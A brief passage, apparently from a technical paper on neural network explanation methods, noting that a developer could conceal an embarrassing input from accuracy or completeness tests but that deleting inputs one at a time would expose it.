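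A developer could hide an embarrassing input in this way, and tests of accuracy or completeness would not detect this. Deleting the inputs one at a time would detect it, because the effects of deletion depend only on the function the network computes, which has not changed.
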